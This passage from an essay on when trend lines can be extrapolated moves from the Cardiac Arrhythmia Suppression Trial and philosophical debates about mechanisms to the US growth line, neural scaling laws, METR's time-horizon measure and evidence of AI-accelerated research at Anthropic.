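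The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this reasoning, and also included a third drug, moricizine. Patients first took one or more of the drugs briefly, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent could enter the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited had met this requirement and been assigned.

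The investigators had planned a statistical test that looked only for a benefit, because demonstrating harm was not their main aim. Before enrolment began, the independent board that monitored the trial added a warning limit for harm. The results crossed that limit in April 1989, and the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these figures, after an average of ten months:

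| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

This is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients who took the drugs. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high as on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

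The board let the moricizine part continue because that drug works differently from the other two and its early results were slightly favourable. The investigators redesigned the two-week introductory period to compare moricizine with a placebo from the first day. The final count for that period was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board ended the trial in July 1991. Simply extending the result for the first two drugs to moricizine would have been right, but knowing how the drugs differed had given the board a reason to continue.

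Part of the doctors' mistake was to treat a correlation as a cause. Extra beats predict death much as a barometer predicts a storm, and suppressing them would not in itself change the death rate. But these drugs more than doubled it, so they must also have harmed patients in some way that nobody expected. In 1991 the investigators still did not know how.

The doctors knew only one part of the mechanism and guessed the rest, as a defender of mechanisms can point out. But the doctors could not tell how wrong their guess was until the investigators counted the deaths.

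### Extending results from one group to another

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, use the trial in a wider argument. Doctors constantly apply the results of trials to people who were not in them, and many doctors and philosophers think that knowing the mechanism can justify this. If a trial left out everyone over 60, for example, a doctor might still expect the drug to work for a patient of 61, whose body has hardly changed, but not for one of 90. Howick and colleagues see four problems with such reasoning:

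1. People rarely identify every mechanism that a treatment sets off. Doctors gave thalidomide to relieve morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects.
2. Scientists usually discover mechanisms in laboratories, where they shut out interference, and the same mechanisms may behave differently elsewhere. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. In a clinical study, it did not lower the levels of the steroids that the researchers measured.
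3. A mechanism can have opposite effects on different occasions. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse.
4. To know that two groups share a mechanism, we may already need to know how the treatment works in the second group. In that case we had no need to study the first. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

The second problem affects experiments as well as mechanisms. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, point out that an experiment without interference shows only what a cause does when nothing interferes. Clinical trials have a similar limit, since investigators sometimes exclude up to 90 per cent of potential participants. The third problem matters more to a single patient than to someone forecasting for a large group. If a drug reliably helps 95 patients for every 5 it harms,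 a health service can predict the overall result without knowing which patients will be harmed.

Incomplete knowledge is harder to deal with. Howick and colleagues return to the nutrition programme that failed in Bangladesh, where mothers often did not control the family's food. They imagine consultants who discover this and arrange to hand the food directly to the mothers. Husbands and mothers-in-law might resent the change and mistreat the mothers and children. Acting on a correct but partial account of the mechanism would then have done more harm than the original programme.

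These examples show that mechanistic reasoning can fail, but not how often it does. Howick and colleagues also describe cases where such reasoning would have helped. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks down this drug, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have suspected the danger. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind it was.

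Knowledge of mechanisms is often more useful for limiting an extrapolation than for justifying one. One important difference between a patient and the people studied, such as a weak liver, is enough to make a doctor doubt that a result will carry over. To be confident that it will, the doctor has to believe there are no important differences.

### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel's remedy for the circle is to compare only the stages at which two systems are likely to differ. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, explains Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons that come from mould. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more liver cancer, but many of them also carry hepatitis B, which is a major cause of the disease. Feeding people aflatoxins to settle the question would be unethical.

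The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. Researchers found that the first is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice make the product of the first phase harmless very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, that product then attaches to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

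Comparing rats and humans is most informative at what Steel calls a bottleneck, a late stage that any effect on the outcome must pass through. If aflatoxin changes that stage in humans as it does in rats, any differences at earlier stages have not blocked its effect.

Howick and colleagues reply that Steel has not escaped the circle, because both comparisons relied on studies of humans or human cells, and those studies made the animal experiments unnecessary. Their conclusion is too strong, because the cell experiments showed that aflatoxin damages human DNA, but not that a living person with the damage would develop cancer. Experiments on live rats supplied evidence about the step from damage to cancer.

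Their stronger objection is that someone who relies on a bottleneck has to know that the treatment cannot affect the outcome by another route. The drugs caused deaths by a route other than extra heartbeats, which may have looked like a bottleneck on the way to sudden death.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, adds that Steel's method suits explanation better than prediction. Researchers could look for the effects of aflatoxin because many people had already eaten it. But suppose a government plans to give out mosquito nets, which have reduced malaria in another country. The nets will not work if people use them for fishing, and no data on local malaria can show how people will use them before anyone has one. Khosrowi suggests asking local people what they would do with the nets, though he admits their answers may be unreliable.

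A forecaster is in the same position, because nobody can examine next year's system. The closest substitute is to inspect the parts most likely to change and ask the people who control them what they plan to do.

Acting on a correct mechanism can also change the conditions it depends on, as when California cut class sizes faster than it could find qualified teachers. Trott recounts another of Steel's examples, an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their neighbours, and villagers with little land lost wages. Even an economist who fully understood the village before the project could therefore still have been wrong about it afterwards.

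### Changing the parts and keeping the pattern

We have more reason to rely on a pattern without knowing its mechanism when the pattern does not depend much on which parts produce it. The ideal gas law, for example, holds for both helium and carbon dioxide, although a carbon dioxide molecule is eleven times as heavy as a helium atom.

A carbon dioxide molecule has about 11 times the mass of a helium atom. At the same temperature, the particles of both gases have the same average translational kinetic energy, so carbon dioxide molecules move about 3.3 times more slowly (3.3 is roughly the square root of 11). Each one hits the container wall with about 3.3 times as much momentum but hits it 3.3 times less often, so the two differences cancel. The pressure of a mole of either gas in a 10-litre container at 27°C is within about 1 per cent of the value given by the ideal gas law. Replacing half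 the helium with an equal number of moles of carbon dioxide would barely change the pressure.

At high density the law fails for both gases, but in opposite directions. In a tenth of a litre, the pressure of carbon dioxide is only about a quarter of what the law predicts, as the comparison with van der Waals's equation showed, while the pressure of helium is about 14 per cent higher than predicted. Testing fifty gases at low density would give excellent evidence that the law holds for different gases, but no evidence that it holds at different densities.

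Averages and totals can also be steady because many independent ups and downs cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 houses has a 1 per cent chance of a fire in any year, independently of the rest. Nobody can predict which houses will burn, but there will be about 100 fires a year, and between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. This remains true even if builders gradually replace every house, as long as the new ones carry the same risk.

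The cancelling is much weaker if the causes tend to move together. Let σ be the standard deviation of each of n causes, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in step. The standard deviation of their average is then:

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 10,000 independent causes, the average varies only a hundredth as much as a single cause. If each pair of causes has a correlation of 0.01, the average varies about a tenth as much, and adding more causes barely reduces this. A drought that dries out every roof in the district would correlate the causes, and a few decades of fire records might not include one.

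People and devices can also keep a pattern steady by working harder whenever it starts to change. Suppose a house loses 0.4 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its heater can supply up to 10 kilowatts. A thermostat can keep the house at 20°C in outside temperatures down to −5°C. At −10°C, the heater runs all the time and the house reaches only 15°C.

A record of the indoor temperature would stay flat until the heater reached its limit, giving no warning. A record of the heater's output would show it rising from 4 kilowatts when it was 10°C outside to 10 kilowatts at −5°C. When effort sustains a trend, the effort is therefore a better guide to the trend's future than the trend itself. One example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that by the 2010s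 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

### The American growth line

Jones's main subject is a much longer trend. Inflation-adjusted output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Its graph is very close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes.

Data since 1870 support the figure of 2 per cent. Output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. This nearly 17-fold increase works out at 2.0 per cent a year. The blog Nintil gets 1.95 per cent from another data set starting in 1870, and 1.76 per cent if the series starts in 1800.

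The line would also have made a good forecast. If someone in 1929 had fitted it to the data from 1880 onwards and extended it to 1987, the result would have been only about 5 per cent off, despite the Second World War and the Great Depression, when output per person fell by more than a quarter.

The graph looks smooth partly because economists draw it on a logarithmic scale, which, as Nintil points out, makes moderate changes in a growth rate hard to see. Suppose output had grown by exactly 2 per cent a year for 130 years and then by 1.5 per cent for 20 years. The growth rate would have fallen by a quarter, but output would end only 9 per cent below the old line, a gap of about 3 millimetres on a graph 10 centimetres tall. The Depression and the recovery are visible on the graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but a slowdown like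 this would be easy to miss. Jones reports that total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by only 0.6 per cent a year after that.

Jones also estimated where the growth since the 1950s came from:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research relative to the size of the economy | 0.7 |
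| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

In Jones's theory, only population growth can sustain rising living standards indefinitely. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total number of ideas found, and keeping that total growing at a steady rate takes more and more researchers. The other four sources of growth all have limits. Investment in research, software and similar products has risen from about 1 per cent of national output in the 1930s to more than 6 per cent, but that share cannot rise for ever. The time Americans spend in education has almost stopped increasing. If all four ran out, growth would fall to about 0.3 per cent a year, and output per person would take about 230 years to double instead of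 35. Jones warns that the individual estimates are uncertain.

Like the steady temperature of the heated house, the steady growth line therefore depended on rising inputs, although nobody was aiming at 2 per cent. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades, such as electricity or the semiconductor, may have kept growth from slowing. Nintil gives a related explanation, that many technologies speed up and slow down at different times, so their sum is fairly smooth. On either account, the line continues only if people keep finding new technologies to replace those whose contribution has faded. Jones thinks artificial intelligence might prolong the trend or raise growth above it, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls faster growth "distinctly possible".

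The recovery from the Depression is the best evidence that the 2 per cent growth line is more than an accident. If each year's growth had been independent of the year before, a fall of a quarter in output would probably have left it well below the old line for good. Instead, output grew much faster than that until it had caught up. But the Depression left most of the country's knowledge, skills and factories intact, so people could put them back to work. The recovery is therefore not evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers fell for several decades.

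### Survivors

People notice steady trends because they have lasted. Suppose there are 1,000 such trends, and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking in any year. After 150 years, about 48 of them will still be intact. Each will look very dependable but still have an 18 per cent chance of breaking in the next decade.

Trends that stopped attract less attention. Aircraft became faster for decades, but Nintil notes that the fastest airliners now fly at about the same speed as those of decades ago, around 85 per cent of the speed of sound. Military aircraft have flown far faster, but drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and few passengers would pay what it costs to fly at those speeds.

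Economists also chose the United States partly with hindsight, because it became the leading economy. In 1870 Britain had a higher income per person, and someone who picked the leader then would have followed a country that grew more slowly over the next century.

Hindsight can explain why the trend fits the data from before it was first published, but not why it fits later data. The later data are therefore a fair test of the trend, as the discoveries of Uranus and Ceres were of the Titius–Bode rule.

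### Evidence that a regularity is robust

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if a variety of independent methods lead to it. His definition also requires investigators to find out where the result fails, and why. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019) use this idea in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* to answer Howick and colleagues, taking as their example benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a cause of cancer in humans, although studies of people had not established even a correlation.

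The agency relied partly on animal studies, in which benzo[a]pyrene caused tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. It also relied on studies that had found important steps of the mechanism in people, including the expected DNA damage in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. A tumour in one species might be due to a peculiarity of that species, but eight such different species are unlikely to share a peculiarity that humans lack. Wilde and Parkkinen do not claim that the animal studies would have been enough without the evidence about the mechanism.

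The agency has also accepted a pattern without an established mechanism. It classified processed meat as a cause of cancer based on human studies alone, because many studies of different populations had found the same link with bowel cancer.

Varied evidence helps only if it covers the relevant change in conditions. If all the experiments on benzo[a]pyrene had used much higher doses than people encounter, their agreement would have been weak evidence about low doses, just as tests on fifty thin gases are no evidence about a dense one.

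A rough calculation shows why a varied record can be stronger evidence than a long one. Suppose a robust pattern has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a serious shock and a fragile one has a 30 per cent chance. In a quiet year, their chances are 99 and 97 per cent respectively. Surviving four shocks multiplies the odds that the pattern is robust by (0.95 / 0.30)⁴, or about 100. Surviving about 226 quiet years would have the same effect. The shocks must be of different kinds, however, because a pattern that has survived four recessions may be resistant only to recessions.

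Investigators can check whether the components of an average have moved together, especially in bad years. If a trend depends on effort, they can measure how much effort each further step takes and how much more people could supply. Both checks require data on something besides the pattern, but not a full account of the mechanism.

By these standards, the gas law at low density is robust, and physicists know where it fails. The American growth line has continued through a depression, two world wars and the replacement of most of the technologies that once produced it, which is better evidence than 150 uneventful years would have been. But research effort rose for most of that time, and the record contains no long period in which research effort stopped rising, as Jones expects it to.

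## What kind of regularity an AI trend line is

The American growth line covers 150 years, while the best-known trend line for AI capability starts in 2019. People often confuse the AI line with a scaling law, which is a fitted equation that links a neural network's error to its size, data and computing power (compute). An AI trend line is a fitted curve of some measure of AI capability against calendar time. A company can use a scaling law to estimate what ten times as much compute would achieve, but not when it will have that much, because the equation contains no dates.

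### Scaling laws

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its error. Researchers then measure the error, or loss, on new examples. A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

The usual form of the law, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, give it, is:

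y = ax⁻ᵇ + c

Here y is the loss and x is whatever the researchers increase, such as the number of parameters or the amount of data. They fit a, b and c to their results. The constant c is the loss that remains however large x becomes. If c is zero, the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, in some cases as the quantity increased more than ten-million-fold. The exponent b for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

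Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with two inputs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Kaplan's results had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for the new model and 1.99 for the old one, and the new model did better on most tests.

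Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to one likely reason for the disagreement. Training makes smaller and smaller adjustments as it goes on, and Kaplan's team had shrunk them on the same schedule regardless of the amount of data. In Haavelmo's terms, the schedule had potential influence but no factual influence in those experiments, so nothing in the data showed that it mattered.

A scaling law is a phenomenological law like Hooke's. Researchers can test it by intervening, training networks that differ only in size. Like Hooke's law, it also has limits. Simon and colleagues describe it as holding within an architectural family (networks of the same basic design), much as a spring constant belongs to a particular spring.

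Nobody has yet explained scaling laws the way engineers have explained the spring. Simon and colleagues write that we "still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent b. Some researchers trace b to the structure of the data, such as how many independent ways the data can vary. Others think it also depends on the network's design and training method. Despite recent progress, no theory can yet reliably predict b for realistic networks.

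This ignorance is unusual because researchers can record every parameter and every adjustment during training. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the system's complexity. Knowing what every part of a machine does is therefore not always enough to explain why the whole machine behaves regularly.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts gravity, which acts on the Moon as it does on the ground, with the regularities of deep learning, which usually support predictions only in closely related settings. The description is fair, but Hooke's law would also fail the comparison with gravity. Someone who wants to use a scaling law needs to know which settings count as closely related.

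Extrapolating a scaling law also means guessing where it bends. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch of data can mean either that the loss is near its minimum or that it has not yet begun to fall. In some experiments, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. Their forecasting method allows for such breaks within the data it is given. But if the loss is falling at the end of the data, the method assumes no further break, because "almost anything could happen". This assumption is practical, but it rules out the kind of bend that the spring had above 6 N.

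Forecasters can predict a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do. They cannot tell from a loss of 1.94, for example, whether it can repair a faulty program, so they also measure capability directly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed this measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

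1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a code editor, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half.

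One can write the curve as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply the chance of success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and s is 1, the agent has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at a 4-hour task and an 80 per cent chance at a half-hour task.

A horizon of 2 hours refers to tasks that take people about 2 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also differ greatly between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

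The first two rows of the table below use doubling times from METR (2026). The third uses the pace after METR's November 2026 update, as given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
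| Models from 2023 on | 4.3 months | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times |

A forecaster who extends "the trend" has to choose one of these slopes. If the horizon starts at one 40-hour working week, after two years it reaches about 13 working weeks on the slowest slope and about 100 on the fastest.

The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, because the data had shown no slowdown and small differences in the data would have produced very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose an exponential curve puts today's horizon at 40 hours. An S-shaped curve with the same beginning and a ceiling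 of 1,000 hours puts it at 38.5 hours, and these tests are far too imprecise to detect the difference. Five doublings later, the exponential curve gives 1,280 hours and the S-shaped curve gives about 560.

### Problems with human time as a measure

Critics have questioned whether the horizon measures anything definite. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, argues that the time a task takes depends on too many things. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. Marcus and Davis thought one could assemble a reasonable set of easy tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would succeed half the time on each set, which would make its 4-minute horizon arbitrary.

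The time horizon METR measures depends on the choice of tasks. METR expects horizons to differ enormously across kinds of work, and warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. But the horizon can still grow at a steady rate even if its level is arbitrary. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels.

ErnestScribbler's (2026) re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had recruited faster people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler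 could not check whether it had.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

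This may account for part of the acceleration after 2023. The easy stretch lay between GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes and the horizons of more than an hour and a half that the leading models had reached by spring 2025. The same explanation cannot account for rapid doubling since then. The choice of tasks also affected the slope. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models from 2023 on fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole record hardly changed.

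METR's earlier task set had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results, which cover much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential line is therefore a regularity about work that a computer can check, and extending it to other work is a second kind of extrapolation, like applying one spring's readings to another spring.

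### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability level for each model by finding the values that best fit all the results together. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they took different tests. A common scale is useful because the best models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test, which then cannot distinguish between them.

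Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. This was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The index has no natural zero, so a model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87. The way its designers spaced the scale also partly determines whether progress looks steady, just as the train journeys gave different forecasts when measured in hours and in kilometres an hour. To find out whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fitted seven shapes of trend, ranging from a constant pace to an exponential one. One of them fits a separate line to reasoning models, to test whether the trend changed with the new method.

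### One slope from many causes

AI systems' horizons have grown because developers have used more compute and better algorithms over the years, not because time itself makes systems more capable. A trend over time is therefore the kind of simple relation Haavelmo warned about, one that holds only while the factors outside it keep changing as they have.

The following made-up numbers show what this means for a forecast. Let the number of times the horizon doubles in a year be:

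p × doublings of compute + q × doublings of algorithmic quality

Suppose compute doubles twice a year and algorithmic quality doubles 1.5 times a year. If p and q are both 0.5, the horizon doubles 1.75 times a year, or once every 6.9 months. It doubles at the same rate if p is 0.875 and q is 0, or if p is 0.125 and q is 1. Any pair for which 2p + 1.5q = 1.75 fits the record perfectly. The table gives the horizon's doubling time, in months, if the inputs change.

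| p | q | No change | Compute growth halves | Algorithmic growth doubles | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

If compute growth halves, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 to 9.5 over the next two years, depending on the pair, instead of 11.3. More data from before the change would not narrow this range. In the first row, the changes in the two causes' growth nearly cancel, so the line would look almost unchanged.

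The table treats the inputs as independent, but they may not be. Researchers need compute to try out new algorithms, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. If halving the growth of compute also halved the growth of algorithmic quality, all three pairs would give the same doubling time of 13.7 months. The values of p and q could also change, for example if a new training method changed how much each doubling of compute helps.

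### Parts, capacities and shielding

Cartwright would ask what machine produces the trend. Its parts include chips, power stations, data, researchers, training methods and investors' money. They form a loop, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and researchers. The tests are also part of the machine, since a change in METR's tasks changed the slope.

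The best evidence for a stable capacity comes from scaling laws. Within a family of networks, more compute lowers the loss by a predictable amount. It is much less clear how a lower loss leads to success on longer tasks. Developers have also replaced some of the parts that produce the trend. The models at the start of METR's record learned almost entirely by predicting text. More recently, as Newsroom America notes, the gains in coding and mathematics have come from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for succeeding at a task. This works well in those fields because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

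This replacement is evidence both for and against the trend. Growth continued when the training method changed, so the pattern does not depend entirely on one method. But the doubling time became shorter, so growth did not stay on the same line.

The trend has very little shielding, so a shortage of electricity, new export rules or a fall in investment could each disturb it. Developers respond to obstacles by spending more, which can offset them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A capability line that stays straight under those conditions reflects rapidly rising effort.

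Cartwright's definition also requires a machine to operate repeatedly, and AI development has happened only once. The similar trends that METR found in other fields are not independent repetitions, because largely the same companies, chips and methods produced them. In Popper's terms, "the horizon has doubled every few months since 2019" is a singular statement. Scaling laws can be tested repeatedly, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks and check whether the law holds for each.

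### Slower growth in chip sales

One of the generating conditions has already changed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2023, during the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT, at roughly sixfold. That is a fall from about 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3, so the growth rate has halved, as in the made-up example. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

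The time horizon's growth did not slow when chip sales slowed. Compute may still be important, because chip sales are only a rough guide to the compute behind a new model. Companies need time to install chips and train on them, and they can devote a larger share of their chips to their biggest model. Better algorithms may also have made up for any slowdown in compute.

The compute used for the largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of AI computing power for a while if the run takes a larger share of that stock each year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives 2.6-fold for the most recent year. If the compute for the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.6-fold, the run's share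 will nearly double every year. A share that started at 5 per cent would reach 100 per cent in less than five years. Developers could postpone this limit by training for longer, but growth in training compute must eventually slow towards the growth of the stock.

Raw computing power may also not be the relevant input. Li's main finding is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips are much better at that work than their raw speed suggests. If progress increasingly depends on running agents, either to train models or to help with research, this growth could matter more than the slower growth in raw computing power. A forecaster who knows only that "compute growth has slowed" doesn't yet know which growth rate to use.

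### Faster research at Anthropic

The main evidence of a change in the other direction comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

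Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. The trend also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise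 an unchanged pace. That reading doesn't fit the data once internal models are included. Forecasters who use only public data may therefore be extending a trend that no longer matches the company's own measurements.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI systems' help with the research, but calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

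The negative conclusion is the kind of irregular reading that Haavelmo's argument shows to be valuable. Suppose the made-up equation applied to Anthropic's progress, and the pace doubled while compute grew as before. The pair of values in which algorithms contribute nothing could not produce that doubling. Algorithmic quality would have to grow more than three times as fast as before if p and q were both 0.5, and slightly more than twice as fast if p were 0.125 and q were 1.

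A separate calculation makes a large effect from AI help more plausible. METR (2026) supposed that coding agents let Anthropic's researchers produce 8 times as much code. If coding had taken half their time before, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher's total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other standard formulas also gave more than 2. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful when code has become so easy to produce. Higher output per researcher also might not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still need compute.

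If AI systems do speed up the research that improves them, past progress becomes one of the causes of further progress. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 6.9 months and each later one takes 5 per cent less time than the one before. Three doublings would take 19.7 months instead of 20.7, and a forecaster could easily miss that difference among the ordinary variations between models. Ten doublings would take 55 months instead of 69, and the gap would keep widening. New ideas may also become harder to find, as Jones reports for computer chips, and each doubling would then take longer. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

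## The argument that AI trend lines need a known mechanism

The generating conditions of AI progress are changing in ways that could pull the trend line in opposite directions. Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, while METR found that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before. Critics of trend lines can use such changes in an argument with four steps:

1. A regularity lasts only while its generating conditions do.
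2. The conditions behind AI trend lines are changing.
3. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can tell when the line will bend, or which way.
4. So nobody should trust the line far ahead.

The physicist David Deutsch made a general version of this demand in a 2009 TED talk. He said that if someone predicts a trend will continue but gives no precise account of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it".

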